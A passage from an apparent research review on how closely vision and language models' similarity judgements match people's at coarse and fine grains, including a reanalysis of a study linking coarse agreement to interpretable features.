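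Because the triplets are random, THINGS mainly tests coarse agreement. If the objects fell into 20 categories of equal size, about 86 percent of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories, and only one in 400 would contain objects from a single category. Only about 12,000 of the 4.7 million choices would then test distinctions within a category. This fits Mehta and Bonner's finding that, of the networks they tested, those trained on a few broad classes matched the THINGS judgements best.

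THINGS does contain some fine-grained information. When Hebart and colleagues increased the number of human choices from 1.46 million to 4.7 million, their model predicted choices no more accurately overall, but it predicted similarity ratings within categories better. It also gained narrower dimensions, such as dessert in addition to food. But the task used only one photograph of each kind of object, so the choices can't show how people compare two photographs of the same kind.

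Muttenthaler and colleagues designed Levels to separate the grains. A coarse triplet has images from three categories, a fine triplet has three from one category, and a class-boundary triplet has two from one category and one from another. The images come from ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 labelled classes, many of them dog breeds and kinds of bird. To keep dogs and birds from dominating, the researchers merged the classes into 717 broader groups, with all dogs in one group, and sampled the groups equally. They showed each triplet to five people, and 473 participants remained after they excluded people who were inattentive or answered slowly. They also recorded response times, which let them check whether a model is uncertain about the same triplets that people find hard.

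Muttenthaler and colleagues call their fine triplets semantic, but the triplets may partly measure appearance. They told participants that they could base their choices on either meaning or appearance. They also drew all three images in each fine triplet from a single ImageNet class, such as beagle rather than dog, and three beagles differ mostly in pose, age and background.

NIGHTS also compares images of the same kind of thing, but its images are generated. For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make three images from each prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. People saw one as a reference and chose which of the other two was more similar to it. The images differ in properties such as pose, perspective, colour, shape and the number of objects. The researchers wanted judgements that are nearly automatic and that everyone shares,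 so they kept only the 20,019 of 100,000 triplets that had at least six votes and no dissent. In a separate test, they flashed pairs of images for half a second each and asked people whether the two were the same. Similarity measures that predicted the triplet choices well tended to predict these answers well too.

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, call the variations in NIGHTS mid-level, while Colin and colleagues use NIGHTS to measure fine-grained agreement. Fu and colleagues call their task mid-level but also write of "fine-grained visual structure". The two terms are compatible. "Mid-level" refers to content, since pose and layout lie between the texture of a small patch and the category of an object, while "fine-grained" refers to scale, since all three images usually show the same kind of thing.

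| Dataset and task | Grain it mainly tests | Score from guessing | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS: odd one out of three random objects | Coarse | 33% | About 68% |
| Levels, coarse: odd one out of three categories | Coarse | 33% | 62% |
| Levels, fine: odd one out within one category | Fine | 33% | 66% |
| Levels, class-boundary: two images from one category, one from another | Category boundaries | 33% | 89% |
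| NIGHTS: which of two variants is closer to a reference | Fine, mostly perceptual | 50% | Unanimous by selection |

Raw scores from different rows are not comparable. A model with 65 percent accuracy would be near the ceiling on fine Levels triplets but only 15 points above guessing on NIGHTS. NIGHTS also excludes the differences on which people are divided. Doctors may be divided on whether one mole is slightly more irregular than another, so good agreement on NIGHTS is weak evidence that a model would agree with a doctor about this.

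None of the three datasets is a good test of typicality. NIGHTS and the fine Levels triplets compare images within one narrow class, so they don't compare robins with penguins, and THINGS contains few comparisons of that kind. To test whether a vision model shares people's sense of a typical bird, researchers would have to collect other judgements.

### Context and instructions

A table of dissimilarities has one number for each pair, but people's judgements of a pair depend on what else they see. Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging*, varied the context in an odd-one-out task using microscope images of tissue. In the narrow context, all three images showed the same disease. In the intermediate context, they showed the same type of tissue with different diseases, and in the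 broad context, both the tissues and the diseases differed. The context changed which images people perceived as similar. The researchers gave the same triplets to models from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, so others can use the database to check whether the models' judgements shift in the same way.

Context also affects models that learn from such judgements. In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) trained vision models on judgements that people had made about pathology images and household items in different contexts. The models' performance varied widely with the context. The researchers also warn that performance alone may be a poor measure of representational agreement.

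Instructions can change what people compare. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) asked people to choose the two most similar of three objects by appearance, by function or by the contexts in which they occur. Participants judging by appearance were told to think about size, colour and shape, while those judging by function thought about what each object is for. Researchers can therefore vary the two axes of agreement separately, using the choice of items to set the scale and the instructions to set the content. THINGS and Levels leave the content to each participant. The most informative test for an overseer would use the items they have to distinguish at work and ask about the property that matters there. For example, a pathologist who already knows the tissue type has little use for a score from the broad context.

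### Refitting a model before scoring it

Researchers often refit a model's representations to human judgements before they measure agreement. A model may contain the right information but give it the wrong weight, like the toy network that put a lizard next to a leaf because its texture number was too large. Refitting multiplies X, a table of the model's representations with one item per row, by W, a table of weights that can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers. Researchers choose W to predict people's choices on some images and test the result on others. For a model that represents each image with 768 numbers, W has almost 590,000 entries.

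Avitan and Golan tested whether this procedure can still identify the model most like people. They refitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices and adjusted the temperature so that each model's answers varied as much as people's do. They then generated artificial choices from one model at a time, refitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and checked which model best predicted the choices held back for testing. If the procedure works, the model that generated the choices should predict them best.

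The model that had produced the data often didn't win the comparison. With a few thousand triplets, it won less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. With 100,000 triplets it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80 percent. Adding ten more models lowered the figure to about 70 percent. The failures were systematic, since one version of the image-and-text model CLIP repeatedly beat the models that had produced the data. Models whose similarities changed most during refitting were harder to identify from the choices they generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

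The exact percentages depend on the candidate models, and the simulations used only the THINGS task. Comparisons using real human choices are harder in one respect, because no candidate model is identical to the human mind that produced them.

Defenders of refitting can reply that the scores still predict what people will choose. In Avitan and Golan's own tests, several refitted models came close to the noise ceiling on images not used in the fitting, and accuracy was markedly lower without refitting. This is a good reply when the goal is prediction, because a refitted model can help someone predict which pictures an overseer will find similar even if it doesn't work as people do. Avitan and Golan accept that such prediction is useful for applications such as brain–computer interfaces.

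The reply is less convincing for oversight. An overseer deals with the model as it runs, and W is not part of that model unless the developers build it in. A high score after refitting shows that the model's representations contain enough information to reproduce people's judgements, but the model may still group cases differently when it acts. The score before refitting better reflects the model the overseer faces. Near-ceiling accuracy on THINGS is also mainly evidence of coarse agreement, because the choices held back for testing come from the same random triplets. To tell models apart, Avitan and Golan suggest choosing items on which the models disagree. If the models already share most broad categories, many of those items will be within a single category, where random triplets provide little data.

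## Where current models agree and disagree with people

An overseer usually works with a model that nobody has trained or refitted to match human similarity judgements. Researchers have scored many such models on their agreement with people at each grain. None of these studies tested whether people are better at predicting, correcting or relying on models with higher scores, so any consequence for oversight is an inference.

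### Vision models on Levels

Muttenthaler and colleagues scored eight untuned vision models on Levels. Three are ViT classifiers of increasing size (S, B and L) that learned to label ImageNet photographs. DINOv1 and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, the two SigLIP models learned to match images with text, and CapPa learned to write captions. The researchers also gave the triplets to two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

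| Model | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40% | 51% | 92% |
| ViT-B | 36% | 46% | 89% |
| ViT-L | 35% | 41% | 94% |
| CapPa | 43% | 49% | 70% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 47% | 53% | 82% |
| SigLIP So400m | 50% | 57% | 90% |
| DINOv1 | 52% | 63% | 90% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 58% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 59% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| Agreement among people | 62% | 66% | 89% |

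Most of the models do about as well as people at category boundaries. For coarse and fine triplets, we can measure how much of the gap between guessing (33 percent) and human agreement each model covers. ViT-B covers 10 percent of that gap on coarse triplets and 39 percent on fine ones, while DINOv1 covers 67 and 91 percent. Seven of the eight vision models do better on fine triplets by this measure, which supports the usual description of vision models as weak on broad structure. The exception is DINOv2, which covers 84 percent on coarse triplets and 75 percent on fine ones.

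Gemini 2.5 Pro is also stronger on coarse triplets, covering 98 percent of the distance compared with 86 percent on fine ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues call the Gemini models especially weak on coarse judgements, but they mean relative to their own tuned models, which reach 66 to 69 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro agrees with the majority about as often as an individual person does. The Gemini models answered a written question about which image was least similar, whereas the researchers calculated the other models' choices from their representations. A model might answer such questions as people do even if its representations are organised differently.

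The three classifiers show that a model's boundary score is a poor predictor of its other scores. ViT-L is the worst of all the models on coarse and fine triplets but the best at class boundaries. This makes sense because labelling photographs requires only clear boundaries.

Similarity ratings collected by Peterson and colleagues give a partial check on this pattern. People rated pairs of pictures from 0 to 10, either across many kinds of object or within one broad category, such as animals or furniture. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared seven untuned models with these ratings, and five matched people better within categories than across them. For ViT-B, the correlation was 0.23 within categories and 0.09 across them. DINOv2 did about equally well on both, and SigLIP ViT-B, which had been better on the fine Levels triplets, did better across categories. The within-category comparisons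 here are coarser than comparisons between photographs of beagles, since animals differ from one another much more than beagles do.

The choice of training categories may affect broad structure too. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared four older networks trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Ecoset, a dataset of similar size with 565 classes, designed to make models' vision more like people's. They conclude that the Ecoset networks match people less well in most settings, but their scores show the Ecoset version doing better in six of the twelve comparisons, including three of the four on coarse triplets. Its largest loss was at class boundaries, where ResNet-50 scored 64 percent when trained on Ecoset and 92 percent when trained on ImageNet. Still, none of these networks exceeded 47 percent on coarse triplets, so changing the classes in this way doesn't solve the problem.

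Models and people are also uncertain about different comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its probabilities over the three possible answers and compared this with people's response times. The correlations were −0.01 to 0.18 on coarse triplets, 0.05 to 0.16 on fine ones, and 0.21 to 0.43 at class boundaries. An overseer who assumes that a model is unsure about the same comparisons as they are would therefore often be wrong, except perhaps where the categories are clear.

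Newer multimodal models seem to have no published Levels scores. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tests some of them, but on Gestalt grouping, which is how people see separate elements as belonging together. Human-likeness scores on its four tasks ranged from 0.56 to 0.80 for GPT-5.5, from 0.35 to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 0.32 to 0.77 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer versions were not steadily more human-like. On one task, GPT-5 scored 0.73, GPT-5.4 0.45 and GPT-5.5 0.74. These results concern how models organise a single image, so they can't show whether the same models relate lizards to dogs as people do.

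### Distorted photographs

The finest-grained way to compare images is to compare two versions of the same photograph. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) used TID2013, a dataset of 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths, which makes 3,000 pairs of an original and a distorted copy. For each pair, the study compared the distance between a model's representations of the two images with people's ratings of image quality. The models came from a collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers (the type of network that includes ViT-B) trained in different ways.

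Models matched people less well when they were larger or had seen each training image more times. Using 13 million different training images instead of 1.3 million made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same. Overall, the more accurately a model classified ImageNet photographs, the less its distances resembled human ratings.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues attribute the effect of repeated exposure to overfitting (learning the training images too closely). That can't be the whole explanation, because the match also got worse with stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularisation, both of which developers use to prevent overfitting. Classifiers may also learn to ignore distortions. Blurred and sharp pictures of a lizard need the same label, so it helps a classifier to represent them alike, but the raters were looking for the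 difference between them.

If so, the mismatch could mislead an overseer even if it isn't a flaw in the classifier. A radiologist might distrust a model's answer on a visibly noisy scan that the model handles well, and trust its answer on a scan with a faint distortion that greatly changes the model's representation. The overall correlation doesn't show how common either case is.

### Language models, categories and typicality

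Shani and colleagues compared people with more than 40 language models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They needed access to the models' internal encodings, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The human data came from Rosch (1973, 1975) and McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978). Together, these studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

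To test agreement on categories, the researchers used only the models' encodings to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the clusters by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance match with the human categories and 1 for a perfect match. Encodings from the models' input layers, which don't use context, averaged about 0.45. The best layer inside each model typically reached about 0.55. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, equalling or exceeding models a hundred times its size.

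Agreement on typicality was much weaker. When Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close their encodings were to that of the category name, the correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most generative models. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed encoding, did better than most generative models. The layers that best separated categories matched typicality less well than the input layers did, so a researcher who examines only one layer could underestimate one kind of agreement.

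Shani and colleagues explain this by compression, arguing that language models pack each category tightly and lose differences that people keep. To test this, they scored each set of categories by adding two quantities, the information that an item's category gives about which item it is and the average squared distance of items from the centre of their category. Lower scores are more efficient, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the comparison favours the models. The clustering method, k-means, is designed to minimise average squared distance, and the researchers measured that distance using the models' own encodings, so the human categories could hardly have scored lower. But the typicality result doesn't depend on this explanation.

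Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for the missing typicality with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that represents an encoding as a short list of active features, many of which people can interpret. They defined the similarity of two words as the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for either. In their main tests, on a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the correlations with human typicality were around zero for most categories. The features recovered the categories themselves no better than ordinary encodings did.

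Bolik and colleagues also tested how adding adjectives before a noun affects the features. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active for "shovel" should remain active when "yellow" is added, but some of them switched off. Using features to interpret a model may therefore make its individual parts easier to name without making the similarities between its representations match human judgments more closely.

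Models agree with people more when researchers ask them about typicality directly. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to those of human participants, with a match of 0.60 to 0.64. Models can evidently report typicality that the distances between their word encodings do not reflect. These ratings may be more relevant to an overseer who reads a model's answers, but they are less useful for predicting how an error on robins will spread to penguins, because a model can reproduce what people say about typical birds without using that information in other decisions.

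Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, also used direct questions. They took 128 varied object names from THINGS and asked each of 77 open-weight models 35,000 questions about which of two things was more similar to a third. They built a map of the concepts from each model's answers and compared it with one built from human choices. Models trained to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models without that training, while model size and training on images had little effect. Because the triplets were random, as in THINGS itself, this is mostly evidence about coarse agreement. Instruction-trained models may also have matched people better partly because they are better at answering questions in the required form.

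### Kinds of dog in Italian

Most typicality research concerns items such as robins and chairs. Pedrotti and colleagues tested agreement one level lower, on types of such items. They asked eight models, two of which could also process images, to name types of the same 187 everyday things that Italian speakers had been given. They then compared the types that people and models named most often and earliest. At most 24 percent of the top five types matched, and at most 25 percent of the top-ranked types did.

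The dog category shows why those figures are hard to interpret. People's five most available breeds were Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The model NeMo-12B gave German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, Labrador and husky. Naming a beagle instead of a dachshund is little evidence of an unusual concept of dogs, and the overlap would be more informative if we knew how closely two groups of Italians would match each other.

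The invented types are a clearer sign of disagreement. About 18 percent of the types generated by Llama 3.1-70B did not appear in a large collection of Italian text. For example, it extended the phrase for a five-armed candelabrum to one with thirteen arms. People asked to name kinds of candelabrum draw on what they have seen or heard of, while the model seems to have continued a pattern of words.

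Pedrotti and colleagues also compared the probabilities models gave to two sentences, one saying that the most available item was a type of its category and the other saying the same of the least available item. Guessing would favour the more available item 50 percent of the time. Llama 3.1-70B favoured it 73 percent of the time for categories with up to five common types, and 61 percent for those with more than ten. It did better when people's preference was stronger, so some of its errors were on pairs where people had no strong favourite.

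Another of their tests complicates the idea that language models are best at the broadest level. Given up to ten types of something, the models identified the basic category, such as fir, with 84 to 98 percent accuracy. They identified the superordinate category, such as plant, with only 38 to 64 percent accuracy, even though they had 12 options instead of 187. Pedrotti and colleagues point out that the basic name is often part of the item's name, as in *abete di Natale* (Christmas fir), and that text probably mentions types of fir more often than it lists the same trees as types of plant. The result may therefore reflect which words occur together more than how the models organise plants.

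### Are vision and language models opposites?

Together, these results suggest that vision models have good local structure and poor broad structure, while language models have the reverse. But the tests used for vision models differ from those used for language models in both scale and content.

Shani and colleagues tested whether birds fall into one cluster and furniture into another. Their score doesn't measure how clusters relate to each other, so a model could score perfectly even if it placed birds closer to furniture than to mammals. The nearest equivalent in Levels is the class-boundary triplets, on which most vision models also match people. The coarse triplets in Levels do test how categories relate. Studdiford and colleagues came closer to testing this in language models, but they used words, prompts and a different score.

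The fine Levels triplets don't test typicality, which is conceptual, so a model that does well on them may not agree with people that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. According to Pedrotti and colleagues, Vemuri and colleagues found in 2024 that language models matched people's typicality judgments better than vision models did. That result is evidence against the idea that vision models are better than language models at fine conceptual distinctions.

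*Aligned Machine* (2026) compared human judgements with the similarities produced by embedding models, which turn text or images into lists of numbers. Agreement was only moderate. Among models that handle the same type of input, the pattern of disagreement depended more on the structure of the task than on the choice of model. Multimodal models did relatively well on visual similarity but less well on word meanings.

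Image classifiers' weakness on broad relations is real, since it appears within one dataset and remains after allowing for disagreement among people. The weak typicality in language models' encodings is also real, at least in the open models tested so far. But the evidence does not show that the two types of model have opposite weaknesses, so an overseer can't tell which grain a model lacks just from knowing whether it handles images or text. A fair comparison would present the same items as pictures and as words, use separate triplets for relations between categories, boundaries and typicality, and score both the models' encodings and their answers.

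### Whether models agree with each other

If different models grouped cases in the same way, an overseer who had learned one model's groupings could apply that knowledge to the next. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that representations converge as models become more capable, even between image models and text models. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the evidence for the hypothesis came from two measurement faults. Many similarity scores rise by chance when representations contain more numbers per item, as those of larger models do. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

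To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that one model's picture of a dog might be paired with the other's caption for a boat. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best layers, and found the score τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The corrected score is

corrected = (observed − τ) ÷ (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. With an observed score of 0.30 and a τ of 0.20, for example, the corrected score is 0.125.

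Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and their captions. It reduced the correlation between a common global measure of similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A local measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, kept a correlation of about 0.85. The exact distances to those neighbours did not converge. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

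You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure used only the identities of neighbours, while the global measure used numerical similarities. They therefore built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. This overlap also tended to rise with capability, and it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the neighbour measure. When they also required the distances to agree, both scores fell sharply. At a setting where a 10 percent difference in distance reduces a link's weight by more than half, the local score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the global score to 35 percent.

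The new measure of global structure is partly local, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 items, at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links are of this kind. This overlap alone would make the measure rise and fall with the neighbour measure, so it remains unclear how far global structure converges. In both studies, models share neighbours much more than they share distances. By Shepard's reasoning, an overseer who applied knowledge of one model to another might know which cases a failure could spread to, but not how likely it was to reach them.

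"Local" agreement in these studies can also be coarse. The 1,024 images come from Wikipedia and vary widely, so a beagle's ten nearest neighbours may include few other dogs, and two models may only need to group animals together to agree on them. Neither study compared the models with people, and two models could agree perfectly on neighbours that no person would choose, such as a lizard and a leaf.

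## Comparisons across models: which grain goes with features people can understand

The studies discussed so far compared a model's representations with people's judgements or with another model's representations, without asking people to make sense of the model itself. Colin and colleagues (May 2026) measured how well people understood the features of six vision models, then checked whether models with more coarse or fine agreement with people scored higher. Their study is the most direct comparison of the two grains to date, although it measured how well people understand features, not how well they oversee a model.

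### Earlier tests on single units

Earlier experiments of this kind tested one unit of a network at a time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Models whose decisions were more like people's weren't easier to understand either, but that measure of similarity didn't distinguish between grains of agreement. Scale also doesn't consistently improve heatmaps of the image regions behind a model's answer, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based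 Explanation Quality* (2026).

Colin and colleagues point out two problems with the earlier method. The first, which is the subject of *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), is that a single unit often responds to a mixture of unrelated patterns. The second is that people can find the right photograph by elimination. If the weakly activating photographs all show corn, people can rule out the new photograph with corn in it without knowing what the unit responds to.

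To see how much this mattered, the researchers replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right on 60.0 percent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, they had been right on 83 percent of trials for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 and about 26 points above the new baselines, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead of ResNet-50.

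### Six models and two tasks

Two of the six models in the new study are the image classifiers ViT-S and ViT-B. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. All except ViT-S are about the same size.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final encodings, with 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. To choose features for testing, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes and picked the three features that contributed most to a simple classifier's output for that photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model. Some features were important for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

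In both tasks, people first studied an explanation of a feature, which consisted of an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where in each photograph it responded. In the clicking task, they then clicked where in a new photograph they expected the feature to respond. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

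The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. For plausibility, they used CLIP to measure how well a description matched close-ups of the places where the feature responded most. For consensus, which the paper calls agreement, they measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

### How the click score works

The raw material for the click score is a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the one the person clicked, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

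s = 0.5 × p ÷ m if p is below m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m) otherwise.

A click where activation is average therefore scores 0.5, and a click where it is strongest scores 1. If a feature responds to a bird's beak and barely at all elsewhere, 70 percent of pixels might have below-average activation. A click at the 91st percentile would then score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.85, and one at the 35th percentile would score 0.25.

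Colin and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that random clicks would average 0.5 for any feature, but their formula gives an average of 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 only when m is 0.5. For the beak feature, the average is 0.40. They have since dropped the claim and now say only that the average activation corresponds to a score of 0.5. The error is unlikely to have produced the main findings. Features that respond in a small area usually have a high m, so random clicks on them score lower, yet models with such features did best.

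The formula also doesn't correct for people's habits, such as clicking on the main object. Someone who did this and ignored the explanation would still score well on any feature that responds to main objects. A control group that clicked without seeing an explanation would show how much of each model's score comes from such habits.

### The published results

ViT-B had the highest median click score, 86.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and DINOv2 had the lowest, 71.0. The descriptions gave a similar ranking, and the two classifiers scored higher than the four foundation models on both measures. The researchers then correlated the six models' scores with other properties of the models.

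| Property of the model | Correlation with click score | Correlation with plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse agreement, THINGS | 0.84 (p = 0.036) | 0.85 (p = 0.030) |
| Coarse agreement, Levels | 0.71 (p = 0.110) | 0.60 (p = 0.205) |
| Class-boundary agreement, Levels | 0.58 (p = 0.223) | 0.72 (p = 0.110) |
| Fine agreement, Levels | 0.20 (p = 0.705) | 0.26 (p = 0.617) |
| Fine agreement, NIGHTS | −0.41 (p = 0.418) | −0.47 (p = 0.347) |
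| Locality of features | 0.91 (p = 0.011) | 0.99 (p < 0.001) |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 (p = 0.333) | −0.60 (p = 0.209) |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 (p = 0.273) | −0.77 (p = 0.072) |

With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual level. The correlations for locality and for coarse agreement on THINGS exceed it, while those for fine agreement and task performance don't. The correlation for a model's tendency to rely on the same image regions as people isn't significant either (0.14).

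Colin and colleagues conclude that shared broad categories matter more than visual detail. Research on the psychology of categories predicts the same for novices, and the participants were members of the public looking at everyday photographs. The study recruited no experts, so it can't show whether they would gain from fine-grained agreement in their own domain.

### Recalculating the main correlation

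The paper describes the coefficient of 0.84 as a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. Readers can check this using each model's scores, which the same group published in a conference abstract, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre). The table below uses those scores, except for DINOv3's click score, which is the more exact 79.6 from the main paper.

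| Model | Click score | Coarse agreement (THINGS) | Fine agreement (NIGHTS) | Click rank | Coarse rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 50.6% | 83.9% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 47.5% | 85.2% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 50.7% | 83.5% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 43.3% | 87.8% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 40.8% | 85.1% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 6 | 5 | 1 |

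The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. The click scores average 78.0 and the coarse scores 45.8. The products of each model's two deviations from these averages sum to 106.9, and the squared deviations sum to 167.3 and 96.4. The correlation is 106.9 ÷ √(167.3 × 96.4) = 0.84, which matches the published figure.

The Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n³ − n),

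where n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 210 = 0.77. In fact no ranking of six models without ties can give 0.84, because the possible values nearest to it are 0.83 and 0.89. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, and 74 of them would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.77. The exact p-value is therefore 74 ÷ 720, or about 0.10, which is not significant.

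The rank correlation is also fragile. CLIP and DINOv3 differ by 0.1 points on clicks, and the abstract rounds DINOv3 up to 80, which puts it ahead of CLIP. If those two models swap ranks, the squared rank differences add up to 14, ρ falls to 0.60 and p rises to 0.24.

None of this makes the Pearson correlation wrong. It uses more of the information in the scores, and it doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out each model in turn gives values from 0.77 to 0.92. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, the model scores changed and the Pearson correlation with coarse agreement fell to 0.77 (p = 0.07), but it remained positive. Six models are too few to show how strong the relationship is. A 95 percent confidence interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.10 to 0.98. The researchers also tested eleven properties against each score, and a standard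 correction for that many tests requires a p-value below 0.005. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility meets that standard.

The descriptions provide weaker support than the paper suggests. The paper reports the same correlations with coarse agreement for both consensus and plausibility, 0.85 on THINGS and 0.60 on Levels. But the published consensus scores give a Pearson correlation of only 0.58 on THINGS (p = 0.23), so one set of figures may have been printed twice. The plausibility result depends partly on the choice of CLIP to score the descriptions, and CLIP is also one of the six models under test. The researchers also published scores from six other image-and-text models, which correlate with coarse agreement at 0.37 to 0.83.

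The result on Levels raises a different problem. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' table, coarse scores rank the four models with matching names in exactly the reverse of their order on clicks, with DINOv2 first and ViT-B last. The table omits CLIP and DINOv3, but their click scores are so close to average that no realistic Levels scores for them could make the correlation positive, let alone 0.71. The two groups presumably used different versions of the models or took the representations from different places, but Colin and colleagues' tables don't give Levels scores by model, so the cause is unclear. If such choices can reverse the order of the models, a finding about coarse agreement needs to hold under more than one set of choices.

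### Why fine agreement may have shown no effect

The six models differ little in fine agreement. Their NIGHTS scores range from 83.5 to 87.8 percent, a spread of 4.3 points, compared with 9.9 points for coarse agreement on THINGS. In these data, a model's click score rises by about 1.1 points for each point of coarse agreement. If fine agreement had the same effect per point, it would account for a difference of less than 5 points in click scores between the models with the highest and lowest fine agreement. Click scores differ by as much as 15 points, so other differences between models could easily hide an effect of that size. The confidence interval around the correlation of −0.41 runs from about −0.92 to 0.60, which is consistent with either a substantial benefit or substantial harm.

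Coarse and fine agreement are also negatively correlated across the six models (−0.74), so a model with good fine agreement tends to have poor coarse agreement. If coarse agreement helps people understand features, fine agreement will look harmful even if it does no harm. Controlling for coarse agreement changes the correlation between fine agreement and click scores from −0.41 to 0.58. The new figure is far from significant (p = 0.31) and too uncertain to rely on, but the change shows that the original correlation is weak evidence about the effect of fine agreement by itself.

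An experiment can move fine agreement outside this narrow range. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports that DINOv2's click score rose from 71.2 to 86.8 after tuning on NIGHTS.

Restricted range is a less convincing explanation for the null result on Levels, because the fine scores of the four models with matching names ranged from 46 to 58 percent in Muttenthaler and colleagues' table. Fine Levels triplets also test different things from NIGHTS, so two weak correlations are somewhat better evidence than one, though both come from the same six models.

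Colin and colleagues describe fine agreement as uniformly high, citing Gröger and colleagues. But Gröger and colleagues compared models with one another, not with people, and even the claim about models depends on the measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers disagree about whether models share local or coarse structure because they use different criteria. For instance, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a large set of images than in a small one, so the same test becomes finer as the set grows.

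### Locality as a rival explanation

Locality is how far a feature's response is confined to a small region of an image. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps with the Hoyer index,

H = (√n − L₁ ÷ L₂) ÷ (√n − 1),

where n is the number of pixels, L₁ is the sum of their values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In an image of four pixels with values 1, 1, 1 and 1, L₁ is 4 and L₂ is 2, so H is 0. With values 1, 0, 0 and 0, both are 1 and H is 1. With values 1, 1, 0 and 0, H is 0.59, wherever the two active pixels are.

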